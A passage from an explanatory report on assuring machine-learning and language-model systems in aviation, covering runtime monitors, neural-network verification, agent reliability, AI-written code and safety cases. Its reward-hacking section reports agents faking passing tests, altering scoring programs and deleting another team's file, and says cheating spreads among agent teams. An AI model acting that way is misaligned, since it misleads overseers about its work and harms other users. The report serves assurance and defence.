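2. The monitor predicts the state the aircraft would be in a moment later if it obeyed.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the aircraft safe from that state.
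4. If it could, the switch passes the command on. If not, the switch gives control to the fallback.

The monitor has to check whether the fallback could still recover, because an accident can become unavoidable before any harm occurs. Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and the fallback can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. Stopping takes v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. At 10 metres from the wall, the car has not hit anything, but no command can prevent a crash. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the fallback must take over at 27 metres.

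That distance is enough only if the braking figure is right. On a wet road the braking force might be only half as large, and a car that starts braking at 27 metres would then hit the wall at about 14 metres per second. Engineers therefore have to assume the worst braking they expect, which makes the fallback intervene earlier and more often.

Working out all of an aircraft's recoverable states in advance is often too hard, so the monitor can instead simulate the fallback's manoeuvre in every cycle. Auto GCAS, for example, predicts the path of its own pull-up and compares it with a terrain map plus a margin. Most aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the simulated manoeuvre has to end in something the aircraft can keep doing safely, such as circling at a safe height.

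With this method, even the fallback can be an unproven component. The monitor checks each escape route the fallback proposes and stores the last one that passed. If the next proposal is bad, the aircraft follows the stored route. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that the method is safe. In its case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

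The proof assumes that the monitor has correct data on where the aircraft is and how it moves. If a navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the systems it depends on and does not intervene if one of them has failed. The original MCAS on the 737 MAX had no such protection against a single false sensor reading.

Fallbacks can also conflict. For example, climbing away from the ground may take an aircraft into the path of another. Hobbs and colleagues report that the best way to combine several fallbacks is still a research question.

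### Collision-avoidance tables that do not fit

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its successor, ACAS X, has a version for drones, ACAS Xu, that also advises turns. Developers use a program to score every possible advisory in advance for each combination of positions, speeds and previous advice. In flight, the aircraft looks up the advisory with the best score in a table.

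*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, found that the tables are too large for current aircraft computers. The raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after developers cut the ACAS Xu table for turns by a factor of about 180, it would need at least 4 GiB of memory, but a recent flight management computer has 512 MB.

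A neural network can learn to represent the table in far less space. Researchers replaced an early ACAS Xu table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 MB. But a network only approximates the table, and a wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

*Reluplex* (2017) was an early attempt to prove that these networks behave properly. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU nodes, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If engineers knew whether each node's input was positive, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 nodes have 2^300 combinations, too many to try one by one.

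Reluplex searches for an input that violates a property, starting from values that may be inconsistent at some nodes. It repairs these nodes one at a time and considers a node's two cases separately only if repeated repairs fail, so it avoids trying most combinations of cases. If it shows that no violating input exists, the property holds.

Christensen and colleagues credit Reluplex with proving ten properties, but it tested ten and fully proved six. For example, it proved for 42 networks that they never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft straight ahead. The other four properties had mixed results:

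- One held for 41 networks, but the program ran out of time on the other four.
- One failed for 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable.
- One, tested on a single network, ran out of time.
- One had a counterexample, an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the table. The researchers planned to retrain that network.

Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could have affected the six proofs. Even a network with all ten properties can give bad advice in situations that none of them covers.

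The method does not scale well. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and checking one property on 41 of these tiny networks took about 110 hours. Researchers have since developed faster methods, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. But *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach, and recommends the Simplex architecture partly for that reason.

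### A table of the network's mistakes

Christensen and colleagues avoid the scaling problem by running the network on every grid point, meaning every combination of inputs that has an entry in the table. Where the network is wrong, they store the point and its correct advisory in a second, smaller table. They call the combination of the network and the smaller table a safety net. In flight, the computer rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and looks it up in the smaller table, and runs the network only if the point is not there.

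The networks are meant to memorise the data, which is normally a fault in machine learning. They train on all the grid points, with no held-out test data, because they never receive a new point.

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
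| Size of the table of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit into 512 MB, and on a workstation they return a result in under 0.1 milliseconds. A poor network is no less safe than a good one, because its extra mistakes only make the table of mistakes longer.

The guarantee covers only the grid points. Bearings are 9 degrees apart in the horizontal system, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's assumed position by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 1,650 feet sideways at a distance of 21,000 feet. The original tables interpolate between grid points instead of rounding. For an earlier safety net in 2021, Damour and colleagues checked whole regions between the grid points, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Neither version shows that the table's own advice prevents collisions.

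The comparison with 4 GiB is also misleading, because Christensen and colleagues worked with simplified public versions of ACAS X. In the horizontal version, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain table that used one byte per grid point to store only the best advisory would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. These tables would be smaller than the safety nets and would give the same advice without any network.

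Compression would matter for the real systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that ACAS Xu has about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, compared with 53,792 in the simplified version. With 40 networks that were still 99.65 percent correct, the table of mistakes would have about 170 million entries. Even in a compact format they propose, which uses 13 bytes per entry, the table would need 2.2 GB, more than four times the memory of the flight management computer. They acknowledge that a full-scale safety net would be considerably larger than theirs, and no one has yet shown that one would fit.

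Safety nets are also impossible for camera images. Even at 16 by 16 pixels in pure black and white, there are 2^256 possible images, and no table gives the right answer for each.

### Two networks that read runway signs

Where no table exists, engineers can compare two different networks. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed for level C that recognises airport signs, so that it can warn the pilots or brake if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission.

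In earlier work, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev and colleagues argued that a network can meet level D under the existing rules. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, which are not needed at level D, so developers do not have to trace its parameters to anything. Low-level requirements are needed at level C, so the new design combines two level D networks with a monitor that compares their outputs, much as two level B programs can replace one at level A.

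The networks have different structures, and different people developed them in different programming languages. One was trained on images from the flight simulator FlightGear, the other on images from X-Plane. The monitor rejects the result if the networks classify the sign differently or if the boxes they draw around it overlap too little. The area the boxes share must be at least 0.32 times the area they cover together, so two boxes of equal size pass if they share about half their area.

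Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that level C adds. They met 14 directly and 4 by testing the networks without running them on aircraft hardware. For the other 5, including traceability and structural coverage, they argued that two networks and a monitor make up for the missing evidence.

The strength of that argument depends on how independent the two networks are, because the monitor has nothing to compare if both overlook a sign. The researchers did not measure that independence. They report how well the boxes overlap, but not how often both networks make the same mistake. They chose the 0.32 threshold so that the system would answer more than 95 percent of the time, not to meet a safety target.

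The networks also share their data requirements, which specify three American airports and pictures from dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk, so neither network has to learn what a sign looks like at night. All the pictures come from simulators. One set, which Dmitriev and colleagues break down by condition, has only 552 pictures, including 48 with snow. Even if a network got all 552 right, the zero-failure rule would only support the claim that it gets at most about 1 in 180 pictures wrong.

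### When the monitor fails together with the component

Suppose a network misreads 1 picture in 1,000, and a monitor misses 1 percent of errors. If the monitor is no worse at catching this network's errors than others, at most 1 picture in 100,000 leads to an undetected error, a hundredth of the rate without the monitor.

Now suppose a tenth of the network's errors happen in fog, and the monitor, which uses the same camera, misses half of those and still misses 1 percent of the rest. It then misses 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 5.9 percent, of all errors, and the improvement shrinks from a hundredfold to seventeenfold. Engineers who tested the monitor only in clear weather would still measure a 1 percent miss rate. Even if it caught every error in clear weather, its misses in fog would limit the improvement to twentyfold.

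The important figure is the share of the network's real errors that the monitor misses, and measuring it takes a lot of test data. By the zero-failure rule, showing that a monitor misses less than 1 percent requires it to catch all of about 300 real errors. A network that is wrong once in 1,000 pictures needs about 300,000 independent pictures to produce that many errors, and a more accurate network needs even more.

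Researchers often test monitors on artificial errors rather than real ones. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) tests a monitor for a network that locates points on a runway in camera images. The monitor checks whether the points fit together geometrically, and it distinguished normal results from ones in which the researchers had shifted points by 184 metres. But if the network located points on the wrong runway, one parallel to the right one and the same size, those points could fit together perfectly and the monitor could miss the error.

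### Monitors for camera pictures

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor and applies them to runway detection.

| Monitor | What it looks for | Example of what it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Conditions outside the stated range, such as too much crosswind | An error in permitted weather |
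| Out-of-distribution | Inputs unlike the training data | An error on a familiar-looking picture |
| Out-of-model-scope | Signs that this particular network is likely to be wrong | An error that leaves no such signs |

Out-of-distribution detectors are the most widely studied, but Dario and colleagues call them at best a rough proxy for errors. A network may handle an unfamiliar picture well and fail on one that resembles its training data. A detector can therefore recognise unfamiliar pictures very well and still miss many errors.

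*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that makes many slightly altered copies of the input and counts how often the network gives the same answer. If too few answers agree, the monitor passes the case to a human expert. This is meant to catch inputs that an attacker has subtly manipulated, but it will not catch a network that is consistently wrong. On a landing aircraft, there may also be no time to ask an expert.

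In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) broke the network's internal signals down into 512 recurring patterns. Some correspond to the runway, such as its edges and markings, and others to incidental features such as haze or colour. Their monitor uses 34 of the patterns to check whether the network has found enough of the runway to be trusted.

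On an artificial data set, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it correctly ranks a random input it should accept against a random one it should reject 96 percent of the time. A monitor in an aircraft, however, has to accept or reject each input individually, and a stricter threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for an AUROC of 0.96, assuming that the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread.

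| Bad inputs missed | Good inputs rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 44% |

To miss only 1 percent and reject only 1 percent, the monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.9995.

### What false alarms cost

Because errors are rare, most alarms are false even with a very good monitor. Suppose a network is wrong on 100 of 100,000 pictures. A monitor that misses 1 percent of the errors and rejects 1 percent of the good results catches 99 errors and rejects 999 good results. If it misses 5 percent of the errors and rejects 20 percent of the good results, it rejects about 210 good results for every error it catches.

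How much a false alarm matters depends on the fallback. A lift door that reopens for no reason delays passengers by a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid hurting someone. A landing system can skip one bad picture and wait for the next, but if fog makes the monitor reject every picture, the pilots have to take over or break off the approach. A fallback that is safe when used once a year may not be safe when used every day, because each extra approach adds risk and the pilots may stop taking the alarms seriously.

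The developers of Auto GCAS gave false alarms more weight than missed collisions. Their first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. False alarms can also leave pilots without protection, because one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

To find out how late Auto GCAS could start a recovery, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers count a recovery as justified only if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Auto GCAS can wait that long because it has precise data on the terrain and its own manoeuvre. A monitor that checks camera images has no comparably exact way to detect when the network is about to be wrong.

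## Language models in certified products and in their development

A helicopter weight estimator does one job, so engineers can list its inputs and limit its errors. A large language model is trained to continue a text piece by piece, and the same model can summarise a maintenance manual, answer a pilot's question or write flight software. It can run inside a certified product or help engineers develop one. The second use is much easier to approve, because engineers can check everything the model produces before anyone uses it in flight.

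### Assumptions that fail inside a product

Learning assurance relies on several facts about a model that a general-purpose language model usually lacks.

| What the evidence assumes | Helicopter weight estimator | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs have limits | 350 numbers, each within a set range | Any text a user can type |
| The developers know the training data | They keep records from raw data to finished model | The supplier rarely discloses them |
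| The same input gives the same output | Yes, bit for bit in the tests | Not guaranteed |
| The model stays fixed | A checksum protects its parameters | The supplier may update it at any time |
| Engineers can measure an error | Difference from the true weight | Often a matter of judgement |

Developers need limits on the inputs to define an operational design domain (ODD) to test against and to judge whether a test set covers it.

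The outputs vary partly because a model normally chooses at random among likely continuations. Developers can switch this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but some variation remains. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding and the number of other requests the server is handling. A busy server may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change how the result is rounded, and even a tiny difference can change a word in the output.

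A company could avoid supplier updates, and probably most of the variation, by running a fixed model on its own computers. It would still face open-ended inputs and unknown training data. It could also restrict users to a list of approved questions, but then an ordinary search function might be enough.

NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical applications unless the responsible authority has approved a documented safety case. It acknowledges that nobody has a provable way to certify AI for such roles. Projects that use a language model anyway should make it decline to answer when its confidence is low, and plan how to replace it or return to an earlier version.

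### From the maintenance hangar to the cockpit

The least risky uses are in office work. For example, one of the ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026 analyses aviation safety reports. A mistake in that analysis might hide a trend but would not directly affect a flight.

Using a language model in maintenance is riskier because a wrong suggestion could send a mechanic to the wrong part, though the approved manual and the test after the repair offer some protection. Under a partnership contract with EASA, Lufthansa Group studied a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model and presented it at a conference in August 2025. The conference agenda (EASA, 2025) gives no results, so it is evidence of EASA's interest but not of the assistant's accuracy.

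Cockpit decision aids carry the most risk of these examples, because a crew may have only minutes to check an answer. Ryan describes another finalist, FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, which helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says that the pilot remains the decision-maker and can trace the software's reasoning. Given the experiments on over-reliance, leaving the decision to the pilot offers limited protection, and traceable reasoning helps only if the crew has time to follow it. EASA chose the finalists from 50 entries and let conference attendees vote for the winners, a process that does not replace a safety assessment.

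The German Aerospace Center ran a more useful kind of test for the EU-funded JARVIS project. It assessed the project's assistant in three phases of flight, looking at pilots' workload, decisions and situational awareness, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. Neither CORDIS nor Ryan specifies whether these cockpit aids use language models, but any that do would need at least this kind of test.

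EASA's documents cover language models only in general terms. The November 2025 proposal applies to data-driven AI in general, which would include them. Comments on it closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper counts language models as AI, though EASA's announcement does not mention them. In September, EASA still listed language models among "emerging technologies" for discussion. An applicant wanting to put a language model in a cockpit would therefore have to work out much of the evidence with EASA case by case.

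### Measuring whether an agent is reliable

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in steps and uses tools, such as a web browser or a database. Rabanser and colleagues used ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to measure how reliable agents are, as distinct from how often they succeed. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking. They left out 24 other airline tasks in which other researchers had found errors.

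Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. They used these runs to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

An average success rate does not show whether an agent's failures are predictable. The measure of consistent outcomes does, by giving an agent that succeeds at a task with frequency p a score of (2p − 1)² for that task. An agent that always succeeds at 60 percent of the tasks and always fails at the rest has predictable failures and scores 1. An agent that succeeds in three of five attempts at every task has the same average, but its failures are unpredictable and it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

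The main findings were:

- Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, much less than accuracy did. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the research tasks.
- Consistency was low for all models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
- Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently.
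- Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better. On the research tasks, however, it had become no better at separating successes from failures.
- Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

The result fits *Humanity's First Exam*, in which leading models also did worse when they had to be right every time. But the study used only one set of supporting software for each group of tasks, and another language model judged the violations. The study is also too small to tell us much about rare disasters. Even if none of its 130 runs (five attempts at each of 26 tasks) contained a serious violation, the zero-failure rule would only support a rate below about 1 in 43. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because repeated runs of one task are not independent.

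Small error rates matter more for agents because errors accumulate over a task. Suppose an agent must complete 20 steps, has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at each, and cannot recover from a mistake. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the task is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. To complete 99 percent of tasks, it could fail at only about one step in 2,000. If checks between steps catch nine of ten mistakes and the agent then corrects them, the success rate per step rises to 99.9 percent and the rate for the whole task to 98 percent.

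### When an AI tool needs no qualification

A language model that only helps developers is not installed on the aircraft, but its mistakes could still reach the product unnoticed. In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA proposed a way to decide which of these tools need qualification. A tool may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. DO-330 already applies much the same logic to conventional tools.

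Qualifying a general-purpose model would be very hard, because its developers cannot specify its behaviour exactly and each update would need new evidence. The practical alternative is to verify the model's output fully. The verification required depends on what the model writes.

| Output | Mistake that could get through | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Wrong behaviour for some inputs | Review, and tests that somebody else derived from the requirements |
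| Tests | A wrong expected result, or a missing case | Review against the requirements, and planted faults that the tests should catch |
| Requirements | A wrong rule that the code and tests both follow | Review by engineers who know the aircraft |

Generated requirements are probably the most dangerous of these, even though they are only text, because later checks only compare the code with them. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) presents a system in which language models write both high-level and low-level requirements for use under DO-178C. If a model makes an error about the aircraft, the two levels can be fully consistent with each other and both be wrong.

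The National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) describes a trial in which AI drafted a chapter of a nuclear safety analysis from a central store of engineering data. The tool retrieved and combined the data successfully, but the government's secure cloud offered few models, which limited its performance. Safety engineers would still have to check each statement in such a draft against the design.

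EASA's paper does not define "fully". At Level D, DO-178C does not require anyone to review the source code, so a team could meet every objective with generated code that nobody has read. Even at Level A, the checks do not find every error, and regulators have always relied partly on competent programmers making few mistakes. A model may make different mistakes from a person, and nobody has shown that checks designed around human errors catch a model's errors equally well.

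### Why one model should not write both code and tests

The invented brake controller has to keep the automatic brakes off while *either* thrust lever is at the take-off setting. Suppose a model writes the code and tests as if the requirement said *both* levers. The code then allows braking when only one lever is forward, and the tests count this as correct. Every test passes, and the tests can even achieve full MC/DC, so only someone who goes back to the requirement will notice the mistake.

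*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) gives two further reasons to separate the jobs. An agent that keeps revising its code until the tests pass may satisfy the tests without satisfying the requirement. An agent that writes correct code may still test only the cases it considered, so a later change can break the others unnoticed.

In one proposed process, a separate verifier first writes tests from the specification and the program's interface, without access to the code. The tests are frozen before the verifier reads the code and looks for gaps. The builder receives examples of failures but never the tests, and a person decides on release.

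To test separating the verifier from the builder, researchers planted 46 faults in three small services. A verifier that started without the builder's conversation or files caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests did, and the difference was statistically significant. The verifier also identified ambiguities in the specification but occasionally expected a wrong result. Using a model from another company as the verifier did not increase the number of faults caught.

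In that last experiment, the builder's programs were correct before the researchers planted the faults, so the result mainly measures how complete the tests were and does not show that a second model is useless. A different model should help most when the builder has misread the specification, although Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to expect that the two will share some misreadings.

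### AI-written code at a car supplier

In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested a coding assistant at AUMOVIO, a German car-parts supplier. The models received each function's requirements and the company's coding rules, and wrote 822 functions for which AUMOVIO already had production code. An automatic checker then counted rule violations.

| Violations of coding rules per function | C | C++ |
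|---|---|---|
| Best generated code | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| Human production code | 2.45 | 0.84 |

The generated C code looks twice as good, but the researchers found that the checker's results reflected coding habits rather than safety. For example, the models included a check in nearly every function that a pointer (a reference to a place in memory) was valid. AUMOVIO's engineers often left this check out because another part of the program had already guaranteed that the pointer was valid, and the checker counted each omission as a violation. The unnecessary checks take up memory and make the program's timing harder to analyse.

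The study did not test whether the generated functions compiled or worked, but it does show that a score can be misleading when a model can raise it by repeating familiar patterns. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) tested five earlier models on writing a checksum routine. According to Zinovyeva and colleagues, none followed the MISRA C++ rules for critical software by default.

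Nine AUMOVIO developers also used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. It had separate tools for writing, editing and checking code, so developers could run a check themselves instead of leaving that decision to the model. They also used the checking tool on human-written code. One of the nine said the output always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time. The sample is tiny and the answers are self-reported, but the developers' caution seems right for code that ends up in cars.

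### When the author works to pass the test

If a test fairly samples what a program must do, passing it is good evidence that the program meets its requirement, but the evidence is weaker if the author was trying to pass the test rather than meet the requirement. When an agent satisfies a check without doing the job, for instance by altering the scoring program, researchers call it reward hacking.

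How often this happens depends heavily on the model. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure the share of runs in which agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures also cover other kinds of cheating besides faked tests. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

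A hypothetical example shows how much such rates could matter. Suppose that 80 percent of an agent's programs are correct, that honest testing catches 95 percent of the faulty ones, and that the agent fakes a passing test result for some share of its faulty programs.

| Faulty programs with a faked pass | Share of passing programs that are faulty |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 8.0% | 3.1% |
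| 62.8% | 13.9% |

Cheating makes a program that passes eleven times as likely to be faulty with the model that cheats most, but hardly changes that likelihood with the model that cheats least. Companies that have to keep their code on their own computers may have fewer models to choose from that rarely cheat. Freely downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

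An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated.

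A development team should therefore not only reject a faked result but also remove it from the shared record, so that other agents cannot read it. The team should also keep the acceptance tests where the agents that write the code cannot see or change them, and run those tests on a clean copy of the program.

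## The safety case, the approval and changes after release

By the end of development, the applicant has hazard analyses, review records, test results, simulator trials and perhaps proofs. No single document shows that the product is safe enough to release, so someone has to explain why the evidence as a whole does, and an authority has to decide whether to accept the explanation.

### A small safety case for the invented brakes

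A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for a British defence laboratory, build safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. An argument explains why evidence or a group of smaller claims justifies a larger claim.

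For the invented automatic brakes, the top claim might be:

> The automatic brakes are acceptably safe on this type of aircraft.

Nobody can check this claim without its context. Here "acceptably safe" means that every failure condition stays within the FAA's limits. The claim applies to an aircraft that lands on paved runways, with crews trained on the "no automatic brakes" warning and mechanics who follow the maintenance programme. The engineers then divide the top claim into sub-claims that evidence can support.

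| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers have found every way the brakes could contribute to an accident | Functional hazard assessment and STPA | No airline pilot or mechanic took part |
| Unwanted braking above V1 happens less than once in a billion flight hours | Fault tree, search for shared causes, Level A records | Both channels use the same ground-speed signal |
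| Crews who see the warning stop safely with the pedals | Simulator trial in which all 20 crews stopped | The crews knew the warning was coming |
| The aircraft carries the software that the team verified | Configuration records | A mechanic could load an older version |

Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim, as when the crews in the trial knew what to expect. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a crew running off the runway in a later trial.

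The team can answer a defeater with better evidence, for example by repeating the trial with crews who expect an ordinary landing. It can also change the system, perhaps by giving one channel a separate speed sensor, or make a weaker claim. The team records any remaining doubt in the case as a residual doubt, so that the authority knows what it is accepting.

### Standards that ask for evidence and standards that ask for an argument

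An applicant following DO-178C only has to show that it has met the standard's objectives, and does not have to write a safety case for the software.

Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, the maker writes a safety case and assessors judge whether it is reasonably complete and well formed. The standard requires certain documents, such as a log of hazards, but no particular development process. It also sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark for safety. A city told that a driverless taxi conforms to UL 4600 therefore still has to ask what level of risk the company was aiming for.

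British regulators have required safety cases in several industries for decades. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Lord Cullen led the Piper Alpha inquiry and, according to Wilkinson, concluded that detailed rules alone would not have been enough. Wilkinson defends the British system against a critical paper by Nancy Leveson.

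A list of required evidence is easier to audit and treats competitors alike. It also preserves lessons from accidents that a new company's engineers may never have heard of. But writing the list requires enough knowledge of the technology. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that this is a problem for cars driven entirely by a single AI system, because no validated standards exist for them.

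A safety case can cover a new technology, but the examiner must be skilled enough to find gaps in the argument. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators. Nobody has measured DO-178C's effect on failure rates either, so the lack of evidence is a poor reason to prefer one approach over the other. Companies can also combine a standard with a safety case. A car maker may use its ISO 26262 records as evidence in a UL 4600 safety case and write new arguments only for what those records do not cover.

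### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had handed over a safety case for the aircraft in 2004 and 2005.

Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official inquiry, summarised its findings in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He called the Nimrod safety case "paper safety". It took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, but 40 percent of the risks in it had not been dealt with properly, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew that the safety case existed. According to the inquiry's report, BAE Systems deliberately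 did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left "Open" and "Unclassified". Haddon-Cave named three of the company's managers as bearing primary responsibility.

Haddon-Cave's broader criticism was that military safety cases had become self-fulfilling prophecies. Their writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe. This was especially tempting with the Nimrod, because the type had flown for more than 30 years, people assumed it was safe, and the customer wanted to hear that it was. Audits did not correct the problem, because auditors tended to check whether the writers had followed the procedure.

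Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. The inquiry recommended calling them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them. A new name probably changes little by itself. Involving mechanics is a better remedy, because Nimrods had leaked fuel since the 1970s and the people who repaired the leaks had no part in the analysis. Britain's military regulator, the MAA, still devotes a chapter of its manual, *MASSC*, to these pitfalls, and the nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors a list of them.

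### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, accept that people who build a case for a system tend to see what they hope to see. They therefore require the team to search for defeaters and to record each one and how it was dealt with. A second team can also write a countercase to show that the system is unsafe, and one strong defeater is enough for it to succeed.

They also want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that the sub-claims guarantee the claim above them. If engineers conclude that the brakes are safe because they have dealt with four hazards, they also need to claim that there are only four, and to support that claim with its own evidence. Stating the claim makes the gap in the argument explicit, although nobody can be certain that a list of hazards is complete.

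Evidence should also distinguish a true claim from a false one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a measure that compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true with how likely it would be if c were false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

All 20 crews stopped safely in the simulator trial. If airline crews reliably stop in service, the chance of this result might be 95 percent. If they don't, it might still be 80 percent, because the crews in the trial knew that the warning was coming. The trial then scores (0.95 − 0.80) / (0.95 + 0.80), or 0.09, which is close to worthless. With crews who had no advance notice, the 80 percent might fall to 10 percent, and the score would rise to 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise rough judgements such as "low" or "high" instead of numbers, but either way it helps to ask how likely the evidence would be if the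 claim were false. For example, almost any system can pass 3,000 tests if the testers ignore the failures in between.

The more claims a safety argument depends on, the more confident engineers must be in each one. If a top claim depends on 20 independent claims and the engineers are 95 percent sure of each, they can be only 36 percent sure that all 20 are true. To be 90 percent sure of the top claim, they would need about 99.5 percent confidence in each.

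Calculations of confidence in a safety case are hard to trust. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 published methods and found that every one could give implausible results. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who work on real cases. The interviewees preferred peer review, defeaters and checklists to numerical scores. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts, so the sample may not be typical.

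A team may also list many defeaters that are easy to answer and present the long list as a sign of rigour. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore proposes a standard record for each defeater, with its severity and the reason for dismissing it, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried Assurance 2.0 on a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the case, that monitoring detects all new attacks within a day, had an obvious defeater. However, Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for deciding when the evidence is sufficient.

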